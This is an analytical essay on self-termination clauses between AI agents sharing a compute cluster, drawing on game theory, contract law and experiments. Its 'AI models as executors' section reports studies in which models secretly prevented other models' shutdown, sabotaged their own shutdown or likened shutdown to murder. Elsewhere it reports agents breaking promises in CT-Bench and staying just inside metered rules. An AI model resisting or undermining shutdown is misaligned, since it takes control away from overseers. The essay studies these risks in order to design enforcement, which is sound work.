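Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even when the code had no comments or revealing class names. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is high for a decision that depends on a single reading. The researchers also had agents write programs to play against each other and simulated which types of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma,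 populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Contests between people's programs have been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. The paper instead has language models interpret strategies written in prose, and argues that two strategies with similar conditional promises will recognise each other and cooperate.

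A self-termination clause needs less than any of these methods, because A only has to verify that B has signed and that the host can carry out the shutdown. A doesn't have to predict B's agent from its code. Comparing texts is also much safer for a contract than for a program, since two companies can easily agree on one version of a document before signing it.

### Agreements that continue over time

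If two agents share the cluster every day, the loss can come from the agreement itself, because an agent that the host shuts down loses all its later gains. The value of those gains depends on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff tomorrow compared with the same payoff today. Even an agent that cares equally about every day would use a δ of 0.9 if the arrangement had a 10 percent chance of ending each day.

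Suppose that detection is certain and that an agent gets 0 a day after shutdown. Keeping the quota every day is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 3 today and nothing afterwards. A's agent keeps the quota if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Without a clause, B's agent could respond to a breach by breaking its own quota for good. A's agent would then get 3 today and 1 on every later day, so it keeps the quota if

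2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Shutdown therefore supports cooperation between less patient agents, though the advantage is small in this example. If δ is the chance that the arrangement lasts another day, its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) days. Retaliation works if that length is at least two days, while shutdown works if it is at least a day and a half. Retaliation also needs no executor, because once A's agent starts breaking its quota every day, B's agent does better by doing the same. But retaliation also hurts B, whose payoff stays at 1 a day instead of 2.

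Imperfect detection raises both thresholds. If a breach the host misses has no consequences, δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2p) with shutdown and 1/(1 + p) with retaliation.

| Detection rate (p) | Lowest δ with shutdown | Lowest δ with permanent retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

These figures hold only if A gets nothing after the shutdown. If A can still get x a day, perhaps by sending a new agent to another cluster, the threshold with certain detection is 1/(3 − x). At x = 1, shutdown deters no better than retaliation. At x = 2, A loses nothing from the shutdown, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter it.

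### Dismissal as a comparison

Employers face the same difficulty when they threaten to dismiss workers. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, begin by observing that dismissal doesn't penalize a worker who can immediately find an equally good job. A firm can make dismissal costly by paying more than the going wage, which economists call an efficiency wage. But if one firm gains by doing this, all firms do, and once they all raise wages, none pays more than the others. Firms also want to hire fewer workers at the higher wage, so some people are out of work. A dismissed worker then has to wait for a new job, and the prospect of that wait discourages shirking.

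Their model gives a formula for the lowest wage at which workers don't shirk. Without unemployment benefits, and with p for the detection rate, it is

w ≥ e + e(a + b + r)/p.

Here w is the wage, e is what a worker saves by shirking, a is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, b is the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, and r is the interest rate. The model runs in continuous time, so p is also a rate, such as 0.8 detections a day.

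The quota example fits this formula if w is 3, the daily payoff from breaking the quota, and e is 1, the part of that payoff an honest agent gives up. Suppose b and r add up to 0.1 a day and A gets nothing while it has no agent at work. The threat then deters if a is at most 2p − 0.1. At a detection rate of 0.8 a day, this means A must take at least 16 hours on average to get a new agent working on equal terms. At 0.3 a day, it must take at least two days. If A could restart its agent within minutes, the threat would not deter at either rate, so the host would have to impose a waiting period.

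In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, unemployment benefits weaken the threat of dismissal. An insurance policy that compensated A for a shutdown would weaken the clause in the same way. They assume that the next employer learns nothing bad about a dismissed worker. If clusters shared their shutdown records, A could lose more from a shutdown than the model predicts.

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) find, more generally, that a firm and an employee can enforce an agreement themselves only if continuing the relationship is worth enough more to the two together than their alternatives. If A and B gain little by sharing the cluster, the threat of exclusion will be weak however the clause divides the penalties.

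### The last round

The calculation changes if both agents know when the arrangement will end. Suppose it lasts ten days, detection is certain and the agents don't discount the future. Game theorists solve this by backward induction, starting from the last day and working towards the first.

On day ten, the last day, an agent has no future payoffs to lose by being shut down. Each agent gets 1 more by breaking the quota, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1. On day nine, an agent that keeps the quota gets 2 and then 1 on the last day, a total of 3. An agent that breaks it gets 3 and then nothing, because the host shuts it down. The totals are equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. On day eight, keeping the quota is worth 2 + 3 = 5 and breaking it is still worth 3. The difference grows with each earlier day. The agents can therefore keep the quota for nine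 days and break it on the tenth, for a total of 19 each.

Retaliation alone would not deter a breach on any day. Both agents will defect on day ten anyway, so B's agent cannot threaten to defect then as punishment for a breach on day nine. Both therefore defect on day nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Each agent gets 1 a day, or 10 in total. Shutdown works better because it takes away even the payoff that agents get when they don't cooperate.

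This result depends heavily on detection being certain. At p = 0.8, an agent that breaks the quota on day nine expects 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2, which is more than the 3 it gets by keeping it. If a new rival also replaces any agent that the host shuts down, an agent on day eight expects mutual defection on days nine and ten. Those two days are worth 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 to it, because defecting on day nine leaves it only a 0.2 chance of reaching day ten. The expected loss from a breach on day eight is therefore 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, just below the gain of 1, so both agents break the quota that day too. The expected loss gets closer to 1 on each earlier day but never reaches it, so cooperation fails from day one.

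Slightly different payoffs would reverse the result. If mutual defection yielded 1.1 instead of 1, the agents could cooperate until day eight. Even so, a designer should avoid announcing an end date. If the host ended the arrangement at random, with at least a one in three chance each day that it would continue, the earlier threshold of 1/3 would apply and certain detection would again be enough. A random ending doesn't help deter an agent that knows its own run is about to end, because that agent has no future payoffs to lose.

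### Small and large violations

A clause can deter a small breach but fail to deter a large one. Suppose that A's agent gains 1 by slightly exceeding its quota and 4 by taking over the whole cluster, and that the penalty for both is a shutdown with V = 2 and p = 0.8. The expected loss is 1.6, which is more than the agent gains from the small breach but less than it gains from the takeover. V would have to reach 5 to deter the larger breach.

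Even a V of 5 won't deter an agent from taking the rest of the cluster if it has already gone slightly over its quota, by mistake or because it misjudged the risk, and expects to be shut down for it. The larger breach adds 3 to its gains with no further penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, called the missing incentive to avoid a larger offence marginal deterrence. He wrote that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". His remedy is to make the expected penalty rise with the gain, so that a larger offence never yields a net benefit over a smaller one. Under the clause, the extra expected loss from the larger breach must therefore be at least the extra gain of 3.

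The host could achieve this by pausing the agent for a small breach and revoking its credentials for a large one. At p = 0.8, the agent would have to lose 1.25 from the pause and 5 from the revocation. The host could also keep a single penalty with V = 5 if it detected large breaches much more often than small ones. With detection rates of 0.9 for large breaches and 0.3 for small ones, the expected losses are 4.5 and 1.5, a difference of 3. Relying on detection rates would not restrain an agent that already knows it faces shutdown, because better detection would not change its expected loss.

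The same problem arises if the host checks the log only once a week and shuts an agent down once, however many breaches it finds. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction after n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.8 and V = 1.25, the expected loss from a single breach is 1, which equals the gain. After two breaches, the chance of detection is 0.96 and the expected loss is 1.2, but the gain is 2. After five, the expected loss is still only about 1.25, but the gain is 5. A host that checks weekly would need a V of about 5 to deter an agent that can break the quota five times between checks. If it checked the log after every job and shut the agent down at the first breach it found, a V of 1.25 would be enough, and an agent that expected shutdown would have little time to take more.

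## Defining the violation and making the shutdown happen

The agreement has to define what counts as a breach, which the calculations so far took as given, and the wording affects how often the host can prove one. Suppose A's agent stays within its quota but submits a huge job ten minutes before a deadline that B's agent had told it about. Both agents know what happened, but the host sees an ordinary job, and A can reply that its agent chose the time at random. Economists would call this conduct observable but not verifiable, because the parties can see it but can't prove it to whoever enforces the contract. A clause that forbids it would rarely lead to a shutdown.

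### Writing the trigger

No wording removes every gap of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons economists and lawyers give for why contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee all circumstances, and planning for the ones they can foresee takes time. Some terms would need evidence that costs too much to gather, and complicated terms give courts more chances to make mistakes. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Even a contract to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, since it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

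Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the reward that a designer specifies for an AI system as a contract. In one of their examples, a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term about breakages. Today's language models have learned enough about custom to guess that they shouldn't break the vase. It is less certain that A's agent will act on such a guess when doing so is against A's interests, and a program that reads a usage log can't enforce a term that nobody wrote down.

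The host of the cluster could use either of these triggers:

- **Metered quota:** the host shuts down an agent if the log shows it above its quota of processor time in each of ten consecutive minutes.
- **No unfair use:** the host shuts down an agent that uses the cluster unfairly at the other party's expense.

| What A's agent does | Metered quota | No unfair use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs over its quota for an hour at noon | Caught | Probably caught |
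| Runs over for nine minutes, drops back for one, and repeats this all day | Missed | Probably caught |
| Fills the shared disk so that B's jobs fail | Missed | Caught if the judge looks at disk records |
| Times a large job to ruin B's deadline | Missed | Caught only if someone can prove the motive |
| Runs over for an hour at night, when the machines are idle | Caught, though B loses nothing | Probably spared |
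| Runs over because B asked it to finish a joint task | Caught, though B wanted it | Spared if B admits asking |

With the metered quota, A's agent can calculate exactly how close it is to a shutdown, and a program can apply the rule without anyone's judgement. But the agent can also calculate how to stay just inside the rule while taking most of what the rule was meant to protect. "No unfair use" covers tricks the drafters didn't think of, but A and B may honestly disagree about what it means, and an agent that can't tell what counts as unfair may leave machines idle to be safe.

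The choice of trigger also changes the earlier arithmetic, because each way of cheating has its own detection rate. Suppose A's agent gains 1 by exceeding the metered quota, which the host detects 80 percent of the time, and 0.7 by filling the disk, which no meter records. With V at 1.25, exceeding the quota is no better than staying within it, but filling the disk gives A 2.7 instead of 2, and would even if V were 20. The condition pV ≥ gain has to hold for every profitable kind of breach, because an agent looking for an advantage will pick one for which it fails.

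Economists have found the same problem in pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument that teachers should get a fixed salary, because those whose pay depends on test scores will neglect whatever the tests don't measure. A severe penalty for overusing one metered resource may likewise push agents towards the unmetered ones. The host can reduce this by metering disk space, network traffic and the number of requests as well. It could also keep the vaguer rule but have a violation trigger only a pause, so that a person can review the case before anyone loses much.

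### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, compared the two styles of drafting directly in an experiment. It introduces CT-Bench, a game for two agents on a board of sixteen squares. Both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own scores.

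In the basic version, an agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves and then refuse. On average the models broke 32 percent of these promises, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In the code version, a separate model turned the negotiation into a list of who would pay for which squares. If both agents accepted the list, a program moved the chips automatically. The ordinary-language version had no list, so the separate model reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the move.

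Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards, once per board except for GPT-4.1, which played each board five times.

| | No contract | Code | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Both players finish, on boards where each needs the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |

So the code contract helped, but the ordinary-language contract was worse than none on the boards where the players most needed each other. The researchers attribute the gap to trading. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, while the two players together needed four chips from each other, so they still had to trade for the rest. Under ordinary-language contracts they proposed fewer than half as many further deals (1.4 per game against 3.0). When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94 percent of the time,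 compared with 74 percent under code. Poor judging doesn't seem to explain the gap. The model that acted as judge made 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, each time confusing a square with a nearby one, although this count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused.

Code contracts helped most when the partner was unreliable. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on these boards, Qwen broke all 31 of its promises and GPT-4.1 scored 0 on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 22.8 points with an ordinary-language contract and 54 with a code contract.

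This is decent evidence for code in a setting where a program has access to all the relevant information, as it does with squares and chips. The researchers expect code to work less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome. The evidence about penalties is weaker, because the code contract mostly worked by carrying out the payment. The contract did include one harsh penalty, a score of 0 for a player who owed a chip and had none left, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

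Code also carries out any mistakes written into it. In a sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, one agent twice offered a chip of the wrong colour for a square, and its partner noticed both times before signing. A and B could look for mistakes in their trigger by running it on last month's usage log and checking which agents it would have shut down.

### Choosing the executor

Once the judge finds a breach, somebody has to stop the agent. The cluster example has five candidates, and each choice gives a different party the power to block or misuse the shutdown.

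| Executor | Who could block the shutdown | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent itself | The agent, by carrying on | Anyone who can convince the agent that it has broken the agreement |
| A, the operator | A | A, by using the clause as an excuse to leave a deal it no longer likes |
| B, the counterparty | B, if it prefers to forgive | B, by stopping a rival's agent or threatening to |
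| The cluster's host | The host, for instance to keep A as a customer | The host, if it cheats or favours B |
| Code that holds the agent's credentials | Whoever can change the code or issue other credentials | Whoever can falsify the data that the code reads |

The most literal form of self-termination would be for A to switch itself off, but this would reassure B the least, because B would have to trust an agent that has just broken a promise. As described at the start, A will look for an excuse not to shut down. If B controls the shutdown instead, it can be relied on to act if it gains from A's absence, but then it may shut A down without a breach or demand a favour for holding back.

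A separate program can hold the credentials for the cluster, so that A's agent never has a lasting key. The program gives the agent a key that expires after, say, ten minutes, and issues the next one only if the log shows no breach. It shuts the agent out by not renewing the key, so there is no order to stop that A could intercept or ignore. The drawbacks are that any fault in the program or the log also locks out agents that have done nothing wrong, and that the program controls access only to what its keys open.

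A combination is probably safest for the quota agreement. The host runs the program, A and B can both read its code and its records, and neither can change it alone. The host could still cheat, but both customers would be able to see it.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes treaty-bound agents for states, which would need no executor because they would refuse the forbidden act. If A's agent worked this way, B would still have to check that it really had this restriction and that A hadn't replaced it with an agent that didn't. Among states, such monitoring risks exposing sensitive information, as the article notes. Someone would also still have to interpret the text. The article considers having the agents apply the ordinary international rules for reading treaties, or setting up special rules and tribunals. With a rule such as "no unfair use", A's own agent would interpret the rule first, before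 anyone else knew that there was a question.

### AI models as executors

A host with thousands of customers might well use another AI model to watch agents and stop them. Several experiments in 2026 suggest that this is risky. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes work at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz on seven leading models. Each was given a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to protect the other one, but all seven did so at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate. In 99.7 percent of trials in one scenario, it prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Protection was weaker for models with a record of poor cooperation, but it didn't disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process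 first.

Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford had agents supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language article relaying a report in the German newspaper Bild, says the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases. One agent compared the shutdown to murder if it would erase the other system's memory or identity. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), an interview with the Stuttgart researcher, also gives 38 percent but describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown rather than another system's.

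Critics of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study argue that its set-up may have produced the result. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports that they suggest the models may have recognised a simulation. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team was describing an outcome and had never claimed the models have a real motive to protect each other. Kahn adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro often behaved the same way inside software that companies use to run agents. This partly answers the critics, although the situation was still invented.

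*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another team, tested five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less stable. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different figures when it reran that model. The replication found no significant difference between protecting an AI model from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal, so loyalty among AI systems is a doubtful explanation.

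For a self-termination clause, the motive matters less than the rate. Let s be the probability that the executor carries out a shutdown that the judge has ordered. The condition for deterrence becomes

psV ≥ gain.

If 38.3 percent of shutdowns failed, s would be about 0.62, and with p = 0.8 the smallest V that deters a gain of 1 would rise from 1.25 to about 2. If 99.7 percent failed, V would have to exceed 400. Neither rate should be applied to a real cluster, where the models, instructions and stakes would all be different. But the host can avoid relying on a model to carry out the shutdown, since withdrawing a key takes a few lines of ordinary code. If the trigger needs a model's judgement, as "no unfair use" does, there is still a risk when the model decides whether a violation occurred, because a model that is reluctant to see another shut down may also be slow to find it guilty.

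### The temptation to forgive

Even a reliable executor may be asked to call off a shutdown, possibly by the victim. Suppose A and B split the rent of the cluster. Without A, B could afford fewer machines and would earn 1 a day instead of 2. Today A's agent broke the quota, which gave A 3 and B nothing. From tomorrow, the daily payoffs are as follows.

| After the breach | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The host shuts down A's agent | 0 | 1 |
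| B forgives, and both keep the quota | 2 | 2 |

B can't recover today's loss, but if it forgives A, it gains 1 a day and A gains 2. If both ask the host to cancel the shutdown, the host has little reason to insist on a penalty that neither customer wants. A can foresee all this before this breach and the next one, so it gains 1 each time it breaks the quota and loses nothing.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). Under the weaker of their two definitions, an agreement is renegotiation-proof if it never brings the parties to a point where all of them would do better by switching to another part of the same agreement, such as by starting again as if nothing had happened. The shutdown above fails this test, and so does permanent retaliation, which leaves A and B with 1 each when they could both return to 2.

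A penalty passes if the victim prefers it to forgiveness. In the quota example, A's agent could do a day of penance, keeping its quota while B's agent exceeds its own. That day gives A 0 and B 3, after which both go back to 2. B has no wish to skip it. A's agent gains 1 by the original breach and loses 2 the next day, so with certain detection it is deterred if

2δ ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The agent might also refuse the penance. It would get 1 that day instead of 0, but would then have to do another day of penance, getting 0 instead of 2, so the same condition deters refusal. Penance therefore requires no more patience than permanent retaliation does, and it requires no shutdown.

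Shutdown can also pass the test if B benefits from it. The host could give B the machine time that A had paid for, so that B earns 3 a day while A's agent is off. B then won't forgive the breach for free, but A could still buy forgiveness, because the two companies together earn 4 a day when they share and only 3 after a shutdown. A would have to pay B at least 1 a day, so the first day's payment would cancel A's gain from the breach. The right to demand a shutdown can therefore deter a breach even if no shutdown ever happens, as long as B can sell that right for a high enough price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to the general principle that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one.

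The drawback is that B now profits when the host finds A's agent guilty, so B should not help decide the verdict or supply the evidence. The parties could instead put the shutdown in code that they can't change even if both agree, but then they also couldn't stop a shutdown that both know is a mistake. A host with many customers may be firmer than one with two, since each pardon it grants gives the other customers reason to doubt its threats.

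### The operator's consent

An agent that accepts a self-termination clause risks something that belongs to its operator. If A's agent is in the middle of a task worth 20 to A, it could risk all 20 to secure an agreement worth 1 more a day. A has to decide whether that is a good bargain.

The agents' own caution is a poor substitute. In the CT-Bench games, they accepted a contract 86 percent of the time on average, despite instructions to be selfish. Some of these deals were very uneven. In another version of the contract, the players promised each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39 percent of the games ended with a deal that gave such points to just one side. An agent trained on Thornley's plan to ignore how long it will run would also ignore that signing makes its own shutdown more likely, so it might offer its operator's 20 for almost any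 small gain.

A's consent to the clause matters as much to B as to A, because without it A will dispute the shutdown, restore the agent elsewhere if it can, and perhaps sue the host. B should therefore give the agent's signature little weight by itself. Under a long-standing legal rule, human representatives can generally bind a company only to what it has authorised or has led others to believe it authorised. How far courts will apply this rule to software is unsettled, which is a reason to get the agent's authority in writing. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly recommends that states accept legal responsibility for what their treaty-following agents do.

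A could register a mandate with the host before its agent starts negotiating. The mandate would list the kinds of shutdown A accepts (for example, a pause or the loss of credentials, but never the deletion of memory), the largest loss A will stake, the triggers A allows, and when the permission ends. The host would reject any clause outside those limits. The mandate should also let A stop its own agent at any time and for any reason, because a clause meant to guarantee one kind of shutdown should not prevent another.

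## Allowing for mistaken verdicts

A faulty meter or a job logged under the wrong account can lead the host to find a breach by an agent that kept its promise. The calculations so far have left this out. Let q be the false-trigger rate, the probability that the host finds a breach when there was none. Both p and q refer to a single round of the quota game with one verdict at the end.

If both agents keep the quota, each company now expects 2 − qV instead of 2. If A's agent breaks the quota alone, A still expects 3 − pV. The clause deters if

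3 − pV ≤ 2 − qV, which means V ≥ 1/(p − q).

Only the difference between the two rates deters, because an agent that may be shut down anyway has less to lose by cheating.

The companies must also want to sign. Without a clause each gets 1, so signing is worthwhile only if

2 − qV ≥ 1, which means V ≤ 1/q.

The shutdown loss V therefore has a lower limit, 1/(p − q), and an upper limit, 1/q. Some value of V satisfies both only if p ≥ 2q, meaning the host must be at least twice as likely to convict a guilty agent (p) as an innocent one (q).

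| | Accurate host | Inaccurate host |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (p) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| False-trigger rate (q) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Lowest V that deters | 1.33 | 10 |
| Highest V worth signing for | 20 | 5 |

With the accurate host, each company expects a payoff of 1.93 if V, its loss from a shutdown, is 1.33, but only 1 if V is 20. The best loss is therefore the smallest one that still deters a breach. An operator that would lose 2.5 expects about 1.88, while the operator in the earlier example whose agent nobody can replace, and whose V was 20, would gain nothing by signing.

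With the inaccurate host, no clause works, and the companies would do better without one. If V is 5, an agent expects 1.5 by breaking the quota and 1 by keeping it, so both agents break it and each company ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If V is 10, the agents have no reason to break the quota, but wrongful shutdowns reduce each company's payoff by 2 on average, leaving it with 0.

For other payoffs, let g be the gain from breaking the promise while the other side keeps it, and b the benefit of mutual cooperation compared with having no agreement. V must then lie between g/(p − q) and b/q, which is possible only if

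p/q ≥ 1 + g/b.

In the quota example, g and b are both 1, so the ratio must be at least 2. If the quota were worth only 0.2 to each company, perhaps because the cluster is half empty, and the gain from breaking it were still 1, the ratio would have to be at least 6, so an agreement that benefits its parties only a little needs a very accurate judge. Each party must meet the condition separately.

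Wrongful convictions do more damage than missed breaches. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.75 weakens deterrence as much as raising q from 0.05 to 0.1, since either change means V must be at least 1.43. But raising q also halves the upper limit on V, from 20 to 10, because honest companies bear the losses from wrongful convictions.

### Evidence from experiments with people

*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) reports an experiment on the effect of wrong verdicts, with 390 economics students. In groups of five, each student received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each member got 0.3 points for every point in the pot, so a selfish student would contribute nothing. A fine of 0.8 points for every point withheld made contributing the better choice even for a selfish student, and average contributions rose from 24 to 86 percent of the points.

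The researchers then made the fines go wrong 25 or 50 percent of the time. One kind of error imposed the full fine on a student regardless of what the student had paid in, and the other cancelled the fine. Across these conditions and others with a smaller fine, contributions fell by 23 to 42 percent. The two kinds of error did about equal harm, as the p − q rule implies, although wrongful fines did more harm in one of the four treatments. When groups could bid on which kind of error to face, they bid to avoid wrongful fines. The size of their bids gave no sign that they disliked wrongful fines for any reason beyond the money at stake.

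In nearly every condition, students earned less under error-prone fines than in their first round without fines. This comparison puts fines at a disadvantage, because cooperation without them declined in later rounds and the error rates were high. The experiment is still fairly direct evidence that an unreliable judge can be worse than having no judge, at least for people facing fines.

Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally if people are indifferent to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that wrongful convictions weaken it more if people dislike risk or losses. Lando and Mungan (2018) argue that wrongful convictions need not weaken deterrence, because they can also discourage harmless acts, and that they can even strengthen it. Both effects could occur in the cluster if the meter erred mainly when an agent ran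 close to its quota. A's agent would then stay well below the limit, making breaches rarer but leaving machines idle.

### Why a larger loss cannot replace accuracy

The condition p ≥ 2q doesn't depend on V, so increasing the loss from shutdown can't make up for a judge that is too inaccurate. A larger loss deters violations more strongly, but it also increases the expected harm to innocent agents in the same proportion.

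Suppose V is 50 because a shutdown would erase months of an agent's notes. Signing is then worthwhile only if q is at most 0.02. At the accurate host's rate of 0.05, wrongful shutdowns would reduce an honest company's average payoff by 2.5 a round, to −0.5.

The host could lower the expected loss by drawing lots after each guilty verdict to decide whether to shut the agent down. The host would then set the probability of shutdown, s, which earlier depended on an unreliable executor. The two limits now apply to sV, which must lie between 1.33 and 20, so with V at 50, s must lie between about 0.03 and 0.4. At s = 0.03, an honest company expects about 1.93, and an agent that breaks the quota expects to lose slightly more than it gains.

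The draw must be one that neither company can predict or influence. A company that could not survive losing 50 might refuse even a small risk of it, however small the average loss. A pause with a smaller loss would avoid both problems. Drawing lots wouldn't help the inaccurate host, because sV would still have to be both at least 10 and at most 5.

Whether Becker's advice to catch few offenders and punish them severely works here depends on how the host saves money on checking. If it checks a random half of the agents, p and q both halve. Their ratio stays the same, so doubling V compensates. But if it buys a cheaper, cruder meter, p falls while q stays the same or rises, and the range of workable losses shrinks or disappears.

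Better evidence can make a clause work where a larger penalty alone can't. Suppose the inaccurate host used two meters and convicted an agent only if both showed a breach. If the meters' errors were independent, p would fall from 0.3 to 0.09 and q from 0.2 to 0.04. The ratio of p to q would rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and a clause would work if V were between 20 and 25.

### The toll over many rounds

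A false-trigger rate of 5 percent a round would shut down most honest agents within 20 rounds. The chance that an honest agent survives that long is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, and the chance that both members of an honest pair do is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 percent. For 90 percent of honest agents to survive 20 rounds, the false-trigger rate, q, would have to be about 0.005. For 90 percent to survive a year of daily verdicts, q would have to be about 0.0003.

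Frequent checks therefore raise the risk of a mistaken shutdown. Checking the log after every job makes repeated breaches easier to deter, but if each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false verdict, an agent that submits 20 jobs a day has only a 36 percent chance of avoiding shutdown that day. A host that checks more often needs a lower error rate per check.

If shutdown is permanent and costs an agent all its later gains, mistakes also affect which companies will sign. Let δ again be the weight on tomorrow's payoff, and suppose that a new rival replaces any rival that the host shuts down. The value of staying honest is W = 2 + δ(1 − q)W, so

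W = 2/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Breaking the quota today gains 1 and raises the chance of losing δW by p − q. The threat deters if δ(p − q)W ≥ 1, which works out as

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p − 3q).

Without the clause, each company would earn 1 a day for as long as the arrangement lasts, worth 1/(1 − δ). Signing is worth at least as much if

δ ≤ 1/(1 + q).

With the accurate host, δ must lie between 0.41 and 0.95. Patience usually helps cooperation, but there is an upper limit here because an honest agent lasts only 20 days on average at this error rate, and a very patient company would rather have 1 a day indefinitely than 2 a day until the host makes a mistake. With the inaccurate host, δ would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.83, which is impossible. The two limits on δ are compatible only if p ≥ 2q, the same condition as in a single round.

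### Why punishment continues when nobody cheats

Even if a clause deters every violation, mistaken verdicts will still cause shutdowns, all of them of honest agents. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why the parties can't just cancel such punishments. In their model, the firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price was caused by overproduction or weak demand.

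The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes this punishment more likely. If the cartel has chosen the trigger price and the length of the punishment well, these effects balance and "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Demand still falls from time to time and pushes the price below the trigger, so the firms punish one another even though none has defected.

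Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. But if the firms let a low price go unpunished for that reason, each could overproduce without risk and would start doing so. They therefore have to punish after a low price, even when everyone believes that nobody cheated.

The host of the cluster faces the same temptation. Suppose it judges 100 agents in a round, and 5 of them broke the quota. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, it convicts an average of 4 guilty agents and 4.75 innocent ones, so more than half of its shutdowns are mistakes. If the clause deters everyone, it convicts an average of 5 agents a round, all innocent. If the host responded by acquitting everybody, p would fall to zero and the agents would soon have reason to cheat. The host can safely overturn a verdict because of evidence about the particular case, such as a broken meter, but not on the general ground that agents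 bound by this clause don't cheat.

Green and Porter assume that firms in a cartel can't tell who overproduced, so everyone suffers. The clause has an advantage here because the usage log at least points to one agent, but the cartel's punishments are temporary, unlike a shutdown. Green and Porter also note that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal times to make punishments rarer and shorter. A and B could likewise agree on a slightly looser quota, so that an agent would gain less by breaking it.

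They could also replace permanent shutdown with a one-day suspension. With the accurate host and companies that care almost equally about every day, an honest agent would be idle for about one day in 21 and earn 1.9 a day on average. Breaking the quota would gain 1 but raise the chance of losing a day worth 1.9 by 0.75, for an expected loss of 1.43. The suspension would therefore deter agents from breaking the quota without permanently shutting down any honest agent.

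### When many agents fail together

The harm from mistaken verdicts also depends on whether they happen together. Suppose A runs ten agents under the clause and each has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown in a round. If the errors are independent, A has a 40 percent chance of losing at least one agent, but only about a one in ten trillion chance of losing all ten. If the errors have a single cause, A loses no agents in 95 percent of rounds and all ten in the other 5 percent.

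On average A loses half an agent per round whether the errors are independent or have a common cause, but the harm to A can be very different. If nine agents can cover for the tenth, losing one might do 1.5 units of harm, while losing all ten might do 50 because no agent is left to finish the work. The average harm per round would then be about 0.75 with independent errors and 2.5 with a common cause.

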